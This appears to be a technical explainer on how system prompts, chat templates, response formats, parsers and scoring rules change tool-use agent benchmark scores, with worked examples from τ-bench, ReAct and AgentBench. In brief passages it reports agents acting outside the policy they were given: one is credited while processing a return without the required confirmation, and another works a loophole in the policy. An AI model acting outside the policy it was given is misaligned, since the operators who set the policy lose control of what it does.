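# Prompt templates in agent evaluation: how system prompts and response formats affect tool-use scores

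## How a tool-using agent is prompted and scored

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software it can operate, such as a search engine, a customer database or a code interpreter. The model only produces text. A surrounding program reads that text, runs any function call in it, and returns the result so the model can choose its next step. Researchers use benchmarks to compare how well models do this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for passing or failing each one.

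A benchmark score is usually printed next to the name of a model, which is a little misleading because the score also depends on the model's harness. The harness is all the software around the model: its prompts, its tools, the code that reads its calls, the loop, the limits and the memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and its harness together. Experiments are needed to show how much each part of the harness changes a score and whether any of them can change how models rank.

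### One task from request to score

*τ-bench* (read "tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) contains 165 customer-service tasks, 115 in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one shop task, the customer is Mei Kovacs, who wants to exchange a water bottle for a bigger one and a desk lamp for a less bright one. She prefers a lamp with an AC adapter to one with a battery, and a battery to USB power. If the agent asks her to confirm, she exchanges only the lamp. The agent in the published transcript is OpenAI's GPT-4o.

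The agent sees a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and sets the model's role, its rules and, often, its tools. Here the system prompt is the shop's policy. The agent must identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode. It must list the details of any change and get an explicit yes. It may make only one tool call at a time and may not write to the customer in the same step. The harness also supplies descriptions of fifteen tools, seven of which write to the database. Each description has a name, a short statement of the tool's purpose and a typed list of parameters. The descriptions also contain instructions. For example, the one for exchanges repeats the rule about confirmation, and its entry for the order number includes a warning about the "#" at the front.

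A model reads its input as one string of tokens (words and fragments of words), so software has to combine the system, user, assistant and tool messages into that string. The model-specific layout it uses is called a chat template. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose the template, and may choose the wrong one. According to the documentation of SGLang, a program for serving such models, tool calls may fail or become inconsistent when the template differs from the one used in training.

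The customer asks for both exchanges, and the model asks for her email address. She gives one that is not on file, and the model makes its first tool call, a lookup by email. It must write the call in a response format, a fixed layout that a program called the parser can read. The parser extracts the tool call from the model's output or rejects the output as malformed. The harness then runs the extracted call and appends the result, called the observation, to the conversation. Here the observation is an error, "user not found", so the model asks for a name and postcode instead, and the second lookup works. The agent loop is this cycle of output, parsing, execution and observation, repeated until something stops it.

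Once the model makes its first lookup, the run also counts toward call frequency, the share of episodes (single runs of one task) in which the model calls at least one tool. Some models answer from memory or keep chatting without ever querying the database.

Four more calls fetch the customer's account, her order, and the catalogue entries for bottles and lamps. Of the twelve lamps in the catalogue, only one is in stock, dim, and fitted with an AC adapter. The model offers her that lamp and also a medium-bright one, which is no dimmer than the lamp she already has. The simulated customer picks the medium-bright lamp. The model reminds her that she gets only one exchange per order, gets her confirmation, and submits the exchange. She then sends a fixed stop string, and the episode ends after sixteen of the thirty permitted agent actions.

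The run scores zero because the agent ordered the wrong lamp; the reference solution has the dim one. The run therefore adds nothing to task success, which is the share of tasks whose end state or answer meets the benchmark's criterion. Format compliance is the share of outputs that the parser accepts under a stated rule. The run's format compliance is 100%, since the parser accepted all seven calls.

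Yao and colleagues classify the case as "wrong argument", a failure to reason over the inventory. That seems fair for the misleading offer, but the simulated customer also passed over the right lamp, which was on the list. It is not settled how often the simulated customer is at fault. In samples of 50 failed airline runs, Yao and colleagues traced only 2 to 4% to the simulated customer. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, the successor benchmark, had two annotators read each conversation and found simulator errors serious enough to block the task in 13 of 100 airline conversations and 6 of 50 retail ones. The two counts are hard to reconcile, even allowing for their different denominators, different simulator models and partly revised tasks.

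### The same call in three layouts

The decisive step in that episode was one function call with four arguments. A text template is a response format written as ordinary text, with labelled lines:

```
Thought: The customer has confirmed the lamp exchange.
Action: exchange_delivered_order_items
Action Input: {"order_id": "#W6390527",
  "payment_method_id": "paypal_7644869",
  "item_ids": ["8384507844"], "new_item_ids": ["5320792178"]}
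```

The parser for this layout is typically a search pattern that finds the label "Action:", takes the function name after it, and reads the rest as JSON, a common notation for structured data. If the model omits the label or puts the JSON inside a sentence, the pattern may not match.

In native function calling, the developer declares the tools through the model's own interface, and calls come back as structured objects:

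```json
{"name": "exchange_delivered_order_items",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "#W6390527",
   "payment_method_id": "paypal_7644869",
   "item_ids": ["8384507844"], "new_item_ids": ["5320792178"]}}
```

GPT-4o used this route in the Kovacs episode, as did nearly every model in τ-bench's main results, though Yao and colleagues also tried a text template in the style of ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions. On the route GPT-4o used, the model still emits text, but the server parses it. The format of that text varies by model family, so SGLang has a separate parser for each family it supports, with formats that include JSON lists, XML-style tags and Python code. If a custom stop sequence occurs inside an argument, the server can return arguments that are valid JSON but cut off early.

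The third layout is a short program:

```python
order = "#W6390527"
print(exchange_delivered_order_items(
    order_id=order, payment_method_id="paypal_7644869",
    item_ids=["8384507844"], new_item_ids=["5320792178"]))
```

Whether a harness accepts the program depends on its parser. Some harnesses run the whole program in an interpreter. AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks across nine simulated apps, works this way, according to the comparison of benchmarks in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). Other harnesses use a parser that accepts only a list of calls with literal values as arguments. Such a parser would reject a program that uses the variable `order`, even though an interpreter would run it.

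Developers can also prevent malformed calls with constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a required format. In *LEAP* (2026), for instance, a small draft model predicts an agent's next calls, and its output is constrained by a grammar built from the tools visible in its context. The grammar ensures only that a call has a valid format, so it would accept either the medium-bright lamp's number or the dim one's.

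Without such a constraint, a harness needs a rule for bad output, and the rules differ a great deal.

- In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), the parser strips any code fence, tries to read the whole reply as JSON, and failing that takes the first balanced JSON object. Anything still malformed counts as wrong, with no retry.
- The agent in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) receives an "Invalid Format" message as its next observation and carries on.
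- *SWE-agent* (2024), an early harness for software repair, also sent an error message, but ended the episode after three malformed replies in a row.
- *GPTNT* (2026) has tiers. Its harness repairs small slips silently, lets a readable action through with a warning, and replaces an unreadable one with an action that does nothing.

Depending on the evaluator's rule, one missing bracket may have no effect, use up one of the agent's turns, or make it fail the whole task. A format compliance score means little unless the evaluator states that rule.

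### Three ways to score

The oldest of the common methods compares the model's call with a reference call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the standard benchmark for function calling, does this with an abstract syntax tree, which breaks the call into its parts. *CONFETTI* (2025), which uses a similar method, lists these parts as the function name, parameter names and values, each of which either matches the reference or does not. In one item from the UK government's copy of *BFCL*, a user asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in twenty rolls of a die that shows a six 60% of the time. The model has a function for binomial probabilities with parameters n, k and p. Under tree matching, a call with n = 20, k = 5 and p = 0.6 passes, and one with p = 60 fails. The method needs few resources and no working tools, but it works less well for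 tasks that can be solved in several good ways.

A grader can instead ignore the calls and check only the final answer, which for the die is about 0.0013. But a crude text comparison will mark "0.13%" wrong, even though it is the same answer. Anthropic lists this brittleness toward valid variations as the standard weakness of graders written in code.

For tasks that change something in the world, the natural object to inspect is the world. Each τ-bench task comes with the database writes that a correct agent would make. When the episode ends, the scorer compares the actual database with the one that those writes produce. The reward is a product of two terms, each 0 or 1:

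r = r_action × r_output

The first term is 1 only if the two databases are identical. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. In another τ-bench shop task, the customer wants to know two possible savings, so the agent's messages must contain both "54.04" and "41.64".

This works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until they could find no ambiguity, and ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to look for tasks with suspiciously low success rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises the result as an unambiguous criterion, but the scores can still be wrong. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can earn the reward while breaking policy, for example by processing a return without asking first. Conversely, Anthropic reports that Claude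 Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. Barres and colleagues allow more kinds of check in τ²-bench, including tests on the final state, such as whether the phone's service is connected, and plain-language statements about the conversation. Each task uses whichever checks suit it.

BFCL also compares states in its multi-turn tasks. *Switchcraft* (2026) notes that a model can therefore make a mistake, repair it within the same turn and still get credit, whereas call-by-call matching would have failed it. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports, from a reading of the checker's code, that extra calls are not penalized if the final state is correct, and that steps the parser cannot decode are dropped from the record. The user's lines are also a fixed script, so a model that stops to ask permission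 gets no answer and fails the turn whenever the reference makes a call. In the base category, 322 of 734 reference turns delete, send, pay or do something similarly drastic without asking. On τ-bench, a model is not penalized for asking before it deletes something, because the policy requires it to ask.

### Passing every time

Models vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this called pass^k ("pass hat k"): the chance that all k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

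pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a task succeeds in three runs out of four, then C(3, 2) = 3 of the C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Squaring 3/4 would give 0.56, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average. If a second task succeeds in all four runs, its pass^2 is 1, and the benchmark's pass^2 averages 0.75 over the two tasks, compared with a mean success rate of 0.875. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, is 1 for both tasks at k = 2.

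An agent's average success rate doesn't determine its pass^k, the chance that it solves a task in all k trials. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^3 of 0.5, while one that solves every task half the time has the same average but a pass^3 of 0.125. GPT-4o averaged 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the successes must have clustered in tasks that the model nearly always solved. A year later, GPT-4.1 reached 74% on single trials of the revised retail tasks in τ²-bench. *SEATauBench* (2026), which extends the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, still uses pass^k and divides pass^3 by the single-trial rate to measure consistency.

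### Where a prompt choice can enter

With the model's weights fixed, the evaluator still makes all of the following choices, and each can change the score.

- The wording of the system prompt. τ-bench used the bare policy. τ²-bench wraps the policy in further instructions, including "Always make sure you generate valid JSON only."
- The names, descriptions and order of the tools, and whether they sit in the system prompt or in a separate field.
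- The chat template, for anyone who serves the model themselves.
- The response format, and how the prompt explains it. When BFCL runs a model without native function calling, its system prompt spells out the format and shows a placeholder call, as *Notation Matters* (2026) describes. Other harnesses add worked examples.
- Whether constrained decoding is on.
- The parser's tolerance. On BFCL this can differ by model, since contributors write a new handler class for each model they add, under the instructions on the *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* package page.
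- The error message after a malformed reply, which is itself a prompt, and the number of retries. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) allows three before it ends the session.
- What stays in the conversation history. SWE-agent deleted malformed replies once the model had produced a valid one, so that the model would not go on to copy its own mistakes.
- The stopping rule, such as τ-bench's limit of thirty actions. An agent that spends its steps on retries or needless questions can run out before it reaches the exchange.
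- The instructions to the simulated customer, who may, as Mei Kovacs did, choose the wrong lamp.
- What the prompt reveals about the form of the answer, wherever the grader searches for an exact string.

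## The Thought, Action, Action Input template

The labelled lines in the lamp exchange go back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". In ReAct, a language model produces two kinds of step, actions and thoughts. An action goes to an environment, such as a search tool. A thought is free text that doesn't affect the environment or bring back an observation, but it stays in the context, where it can influence the next action. If A is the set of actions the environment accepts and L is the set of all possible text, the agent chooses each step from A ∪ L, the two sets combined.

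Researchers have since removed, moved or rewritten almost every part of the template, so there is fairly direct evidence of how the parts affect scores.

### From worked examples to written instructions

Yao and colleagues taught the layout by example. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages, they wrote six solved cases by hand and put them in the prompt, and PaLM-540B, a Google model, continued the pattern. Each action combined a name and an argument, as in search[entity] or finish[answer]. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the model also wrote its thoughts as commands, which began with "think:" and got the reply "OK." from the game.

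LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, at first copied this closely. An early ReAct agent in the library accepted exactly two tools, which had to be named Search and Lookup. The later template works with any set of tools, so it describes the format in general terms and puts the tool's name and its argument on separate lines. The template may also draw on MRKL, another 2022 design for connecting models to tools. In Supermodel Tools' *react_single_input.py*, a published copy of the parser's code, the format instructions come from a module named after MRKL.

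Smaller models of the time needed more than a prompt to learn the layout. When Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters on HotpotQA, ReAct did worst of the four methods compared. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs, it did best. *ToolLLM* (2023) took fine-tuning much further, with a ChatGPT-generated dataset covering more than 16,000 real APIs. A LLaMA model fine-tuned on it matched ChatGPT's performance. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) lists ToolLLM among the agent systems that extend ReAct.

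### The instructions line by line

The template in LangChain's *create_react_agent* opens with a request to answer as well as possible, followed by a list of the tools and a description of the format, with one label per line.

| Line | Who writes it during a run | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Harness | Holds the user's request |
| Thought | Model | Free text; the instruction is to "always think about what to do" |
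| Action | Model | The name of one tool from the list |
| Action Input | Model | The argument for that tool |
| Observation | Harness | The tool's result |
| A note that the four lines above can repeat | Nobody | Permits more than one tool call |
| Thought: "I now know the final answer" | Model | Marks the move from searching to answering |
| Final Answer | Model | The text to return to the user; ends the loop |

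The prompt then gives the actual question and ends with the word "Thought:" and a slot called the scratchpad, which contains all earlier thoughts, calls and results as a single string. At every step, the model continues one long document from partway through a line.

The *ReActAgent* prompt in LlamaIndex, a similar library, has more rules. The argument must be valid JSON, the reply must start with a Thought, and the model must not wrap the whole reply in code markers. The Thought must also state what language the user is writing in. The model finishes in one of two ways, depending on whether it can answer, and both put the reply after "Answer:".

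In the library's own demonstration, GPT-4o mini breaks one of these rules when asked to compute 20 + (2 × 4). It writes its first call in valid JSON but uses single quotes in the second, which the prompt expressly forbids. The harness runs the second call anyway, though a strict JSON parser would have rejected it. One possible explanation for the single quotes is that the harness copies the first call into the history in Python's notation, which uses them, and the model imitates it.

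### Why generation stops before the observation

In this template, an Observation line always follows an Action Input line, so a model that keeps generating may write the Observation itself and make up a search result. To prevent this, the harness sets a stop sequence, a string at which generation ends. In LangChain, it is a line break followed by "Observation". The harness then fills in the real result.

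Some models do not support stop sequences, so the developer has to turn this safeguard off for them. The parser treats everything after "Action Input:" as the argument, so if the model makes up an observation and then stops, the tool receives the query with the made-up result attached. If the model continues as far as "Final Answer:", the parser finds both a call and an answer and raises an error. A more lenient parser could do more damage to an evaluation, because it might accept the answer, and a grader that checks only answers could then give credit for a search that never took place.

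Like any stop sequence, this one can also cut an argument short, for example a doctor's note with a line that starts with "Observation".

### Ways the template breaks

The code that Supermodel Tools reproduces shows what happens to several other slips.

- If the Action or Action Input label is missing, the parser raises an error and marks a short message for return to the model, such as "Missing 'Action:' after 'Thought:'".
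- A model that gives its answer without "Final Answer:" triggers the same message. It has finished the task, and the harness tells it that it forgot to call a tool. Even "Answer:", the correct ending in LlamaIndex, fails here. The run may reach its step limit with the right answer sitting in the transcript.
- If the words "Final Answer:" appear anywhere in a reply that also contains a valid call, even in the middle of a thought, the parser rejects the reply. This error comes with no message for the model.
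- Prose after the JSON becomes part of the argument. A text search may survive an extra sentence, but a tool that expects JSON will not.
- An invented tool name passes. The parser accepts any text between the two labels and does not check it against the list, so the call counts toward format compliance and fails only when the harness looks for the tool.

A model can also follow the format correctly but get stuck in a loop or stop too early. Yao and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. They suspected their decoding method, which always took the most probable next token. Kim and colleagues studied both problems in November 2023. Their alternative, LLMCompiler, has a planner that writes out a set of calls in advance and an executor that runs the independent ones in parallel.

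ReAct sometimes repeated searches on HotpotQA questions that compare two entities, where two searches should be enough. With LLaMA-2 70B, about 10% of ReAct runs made more than four calls, usually because Wikipedia had returned too little and the model kept trying the same search. ReAct got fewer than 10% of those questions right, while LLMCompiler got about half. That difference is enough to account for the whole three-point gap between the methods on this benchmark. An appendix gives the two accuracies as 70.0% and 77.8%, but in the main results those are the figures for film recommendations. Fewer than 3% of ReAct runs made exactly three calls. In those runs, a second try under another name often helped, and ReAct did better than LLMCompiler.

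ReAct often stopped early in the film task, which asks which of four films most resembles another four and so requires eight searches. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it made fewer than eight searches in about 85% of cases, and it was less accurate when it made fewer. LLMCompiler made all eight 99% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then added text to the ReAct prompt to discourage both behaviors. They explain its purpose but do not quote it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

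| Benchmark and model | ReAct | ReAct with added text | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.5 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-2 70B | 54.7 | 54.4 | 57.8 |
| Film recommendation, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.6 | 72.5 | 77.1 |
| Film recommendation, LLaMA-2 70B | 70.0 | 70.6 | 77.8 |

The extra text added four points in one case and about a point or less in the other three. On a different step-by-step agent, TPTU-SA, text with the same purpose raised HotpotQA accuracy from 34.2% to 44.6%, although about 15% of runs still failed because the agent repeated itself. A few sentences of prompt can evidently determine how weak a baseline looks. OpenAI's parallel function calling, which can also issue several searches at once, scored 77.0% on the film task with GPT-3.5 Turbo. So most of the advantage there probably comes from committing to the searches early rather than from LLMCompiler's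 particular design.

### What the Thought line contributes

The original evidence that thoughts help came from comparing the ReAct prompt with an "Act" prompt, which used the same examples with the thoughts deleted (τ-bench later made the same comparison). On HotpotQA, PaLM-540B's answer exactly matched the correct one 27.4% of the time with thoughts and 25.7% without. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, its accuracy was 60.9% with thoughts and 58.9% without. Thoughts made more difference in longer tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate was 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. In ALFWorld, it was 71% with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best Act prompt.

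The choice and order of examples also affected ReAct's scores on ALFWorld, though Yao and colleagues do not stress this. They wrote three example solutions for each type of task and built six prompts from them, using a different ordered pair each time. ReAct's success rate ranged from 48% to 71% across the six. They call the method robust to the choice of prompt because even 48% beat every Act prompt, but the 23-point range is nearly as large as the apparent effect of the thoughts.

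Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, varied parts of the prompt on the same two benchmarks. They moved the thoughts, changed their content, and changed how closely the examples resembled the task. They ran the two GPT-3.5 models on 134 ALFWorld games and the other models on 60. The table gives success rates in percent, and each row after the first two shows the results of one change to the ReAct examples.

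| Examples in the ALFWorld prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act: no thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | – | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts gathered at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Gathered, with objects and places unnamed | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
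| Placebo thoughts ("Take a deep breath…") | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Sentences in each thought reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Two invalid actions inserted | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Invalid actions inserted and explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Other goal locations, futile repeated actions | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
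| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Six examples, one per task type | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One of two examples from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that interleaving thoughts with actions contributes little, that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, and that success depends on how similar the examples are to the task. Some of these conclusions are better supported than others. With 60 games, the 95% margin around a success rate of 40% is about 12 points either way, and many of the differences in the table are smaller than that. The published intervals are about 10 points either way, which is the right width for 100 games.

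The evidence against interleaving thoughts with actions is fairly good. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded in 70% of games without thoughts and 27% with them, a gap far too large to be due to chance. All four OpenAI models did better when the thoughts came in one block at the start, though the June GPT-4's gain is within the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse with the thoughts at the start.

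The claim about content is harder to accept. Placebo thoughts lowered Opus's success rate from 57% to 30%, and so did adding explained mistakes. The placebo also lowered GPT-3.5 Instruct's rate by about ten points. These are the only two models in the table for which ReAct beat Act, so where thoughts may have helped, their content seems to have mattered. For the June GPT-4, examples with two blunders more than doubled the success rate. The table shows that content matters a good deal, in ways that differ by model and that the original account of ReAct would not have predicted.

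When both examples came from another type of task (last row), no model scored above 7%. In a further test, the examples showed how to put one object somewhere, but the task was to put two there, and GPT-3.5 Instruct's score fell from 52% to 9%. Milder changes had less consistent effects. Using synonyms sharply lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score but barely changed GPT-3.5 Instruct's, and replacing one of the two examples clearly hurt only GPT-3.5 Instruct.

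Another possible explanation for the collapse has little to do with planning. A model learns the exact commands the game accepts from the examples, so one that has never seen the command for heating an egg may fail for that reason alone. Missing commands can't explain all of it, though. Heating tasks include picking things up and putting them down, yet when Bhambri and colleagues used heating examples for a plain putting task, GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 18% to zero.

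Response format also explains why GPT-4o scored zero on every version of ALFWorld, including Act. It put justifications before its commands or explained why the last one had failed, and the parser accepted neither. Bhambri and colleagues fairly decided against writing a more tolerant parser for one model, but the zero therefore measures format compliance and does not show whether GPT-4o could plan. Claude 3 Haiku never produced a valid command, even after the researchers added instructions on how to write one. Llama 3.1 8B also scored zero, repeating incorrect actions until it ran out of steps.

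The WebShop results deserve less weight. Every model scored between 1% and 8% on every version, compared with the 40% that PaLM had reached. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the shopping instructions no longer resembled the examples because they were sampled at random. But when Kim and colleagues ran ReAct on WebShop with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it succeeded on 35.2% of 500 instructions, compared with 4% of 50 in Bhambri and colleagues' test. Both tests used the same model and a method called ReAct, so something else in the setup, perhaps the prompt, the parser or the choice of instructions, must account for most of the difference.

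None of the models had been trained to reason at length before answering, and the experiment's design depends on that. These models wrote thoughts only when the examples contained them, so the experimenters could control the thoughts by editing the examples. A model trained to reason does so whatever the examples contain, so deleting the thoughts from its prompt or replacing them with placebos would not stop it from reasoning. The experiment therefore cannot show whether reasoning between actions helps such a model, or whether a required Thought line adds anything to the reasoning it already does. The finding about similarity also doesn't apply directly to the LangChain and LlamaIndex templates, which contain no solved examples.

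### Labels or tags

Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *MARIO*, encountered the question of whether these labels suit a language model while training models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They used a ReAct template to collect solutions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because those models tended to produce better work with it. Its Action line allowed "python_interpreter" or "None", so a step could consist of reasoning alone. For training, they converted the solutions into an HTML-like layout, with one pair of tags around the text and another around the code.

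Liao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llemma-34B, an open mathematics model, on the 26,900 solutions in each layout. Over the first 100 training steps, the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, was about 20% lower with tags. They think this is because ReAct-style labels are rare in pretraining text, while tags are common. After three passes through the data, though, the tagged version was only about 1% better on MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

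A gain that small could be chance. The loss figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because loss is averaged over all tokens, including the labels and tags, and a model can get better at predicting those without getting better at mathematics. The result suggests that fine-tuning removes most of any handicap caused by an unfamiliar layout, but it doesn't show what happens when the layout appears only in the prompt.

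### The loop without the labels

LangChain now warns that its template-based agent is older and not well suited to production, and directs developers to a newer function. LlamaIndex still documents the text version and notes that its main advantage is that it works with models that lack function calling.

The template's loop is still in use, even where its labels are not. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, use ReAct as the basic agent in a study of safety checks. At step t, their agent writes a plan p_t (Thought), then makes a function call a_t = (u_t, x_t), where u_t is the tool (Action) and x_t its arguments (Action Input), and receives the result o_t (Observation). Apart from any effect on the score, the plan is useful because a second model can inspect it and send it back for revision before the tool runs.

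This loop has no "Final Answer:" label. It ends when the agent makes no further call, so a correct answer can no longer fail because the label is missing. But if a model writes "I will now look up the order" without attaching the call, the run ends. LangChain's old parser would have sent an error message and let the model try again.

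## Measuring format-following separately from task success

GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld because the parser would not accept the way it wrote its commands. A model that wrote every command perfectly but always chose the wrong one would also have scored zero. A developer would want to treat these two models differently, since a better prompt or a more tolerant parser might rescue GPT-4o but could do nothing for the other. A success rate mixes the ability to write a call that software can read with the ability to choose the right call. The following identity separates them:

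P(success) = P(accepted) × P(success | accepted) + P(rejected) × P(success | rejected)

The vertical bar means "given". In a single-call task, P(accepted) is the same as format compliance. In a longer episode, "accepted" means that the parser accepted every reply on the first attempt.

P(success | rejected) depends mostly on the harness. If the first malformed reply ends the run, this probability is zero, and the overall success rate is the format-compliance rate times P(success | accepted). If the harness allows retries, the probability may be almost as high as P(success | accepted). It can also be above zero by chance. The harness in *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which tests models in a hider-seeker game, can replace an unreadable reply with a random move, which sometimes wins.

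Suppose an evaluation allows no retries. Model A formats its responses correctly on 60% of tasks and solves 80% of those, while model B formats its responses correctly on 96% and solves 50% of those. Both score 48%. If the tasks with formatting errors are otherwise similar to the rest, perfect formatting would raise model A's score to 80% but model B's only to 50%.

### Why conditional success is not a corrected score

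Conditional success can overstate how well a model would score with perfect formatting, because the tasks on which it formats correctly may be the easier ones. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and a model can solve 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. It formats all the easy tasks correctly but only 20 of the hard ones, and the harness allows no retries. It therefore solves 45 easy tasks and 6 hard ones, a score of 51%. Its conditional success is 51 out of 70, or 73%. With perfect formatting it would solve 45 easy tasks and 15 hard ones, a score of 60%, which is 13 points below its conditional success.

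Parse failures tend to rise with difficulty, at least in question answering. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the share of answers that a search pattern failed to extract. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it was 0.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 25.2% on GPQA, which has graduate-level ones. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.0% to 3.6%. There are exceptions, including a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose extraction failure rate was 98% on ARC-Challenge and 83% on GPQA.

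The bias can also run the other way. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a strict JSON parser rejected 58.3% of one baseline's verdicts on whether a claim was true. A relaxed parser that looked for a valid verdict anywhere in the reply cut this to 1.9%. On true claims that a negation had turned false, measured accuracy then rose from 47.8% to 72.6%, so the strict parser had been throwing away correct answers. On claims that stayed true, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5%, so there it had been throwing away wrong ones. (Accuracy can fall in this way only if the strict score did not count every unreadable reply as wrong, which is itself something a reader would need to know.)

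Sometimes the bias is negligible. *FAER* (2026) applied two parsers to the same saved answers to 64 school mathematics problems. The old parser could read 56 answers, 47 of them correct, and the new one could read all 64, 53 of them correct. Conditional success under the old parser was 84%, and the score with every answer readable was 83%, but finding out that the difference was this small required recovering the other eight answers.

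### How small error rates compound

A format error rate that looks trivial per turn can take a large bite out of a long task. Suppose a model malforms 2% of its turns, independently of one another, a task takes 15 turns, and the first malformed reply ends the run. The chance that all 15 replies parse is

0.98^15 ≈ 0.74

A model that would have solved 60% of the tasks with perfect formatting now solves about 44%. An evaluator who saw 98% format compliance and a 44% score would probably not suspect the format. To keep the loss below one percentage point without retries, the model could make formatting errors in only about one turn in 900.

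One retry per turn nearly removes the problem if the second attempt is independent of the first. A turn then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.02² = 0.0004, so the chance of getting through 15 turns without a failure is 0.9996^15 ≈ 0.994. The table adds two cases in which errors are not independent.

| Errors and retries | Episodes that survive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
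| Independent errors, no retry | 73.9% | 44.3% |
| Independent errors, one retry | 99.4% | 59.6% |
| One retry, which itself fails half the time | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Errors fill every turn of 2% of episodes and occur nowhere else, with or without a retry | 98.0% | 58.8% |

Clustering therefore reduces both the harm from the no-retry rule and the benefit of a retry. The last row also assumes that the affected episodes have average difficulty. If they are harder than average, the model would have failed many of them anyway, so its score drops less.

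Real errors do cluster. Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, tested whether five open-weight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters could write single tool calls, using 20 prompts for each of five tools. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, Qwen2.5-1.5B got every call right for the calculator, the to-do list and email, but failed all 20 weather prompts because of formatting. A plain retry under greedy decoding would be useless, since the same prompt would produce the same unreadable reply. With random sampling, the model got 70% of the weather calls right, which suggests that it could have passed most of them on a second or third try. An error message may also help, since it changes the prompt.

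### The outcome classes of AgentBench

An evaluator can separate format-following from task success by recording how each run ended. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) did this for 27 models in eight environments. It sorted runs into five classes: those that ended normally ("completed"), those that ended with a reply that broke the format instruction, those that ended with a correctly formatted reply that chose an unavailable action, those that hit the context-length limit, and those that hit the turn limit. The rates below are in percent, with the two limits combined.

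| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 24.0 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.8 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
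| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |

A model can complete a run without solving the task. Average success rates were similar, at 13.0% in the database environment and 10.8% in the operating system. But if only completed runs can succeed, the models solved about 34% of the database tasks they completed and 14% of the operating-system tasks they completed. Format problems lowered the database score much more than the operating-system score. Liu and colleagues explain that the database format check was strict and allowed no retry, and that some models fell back on a similar layout from their training.

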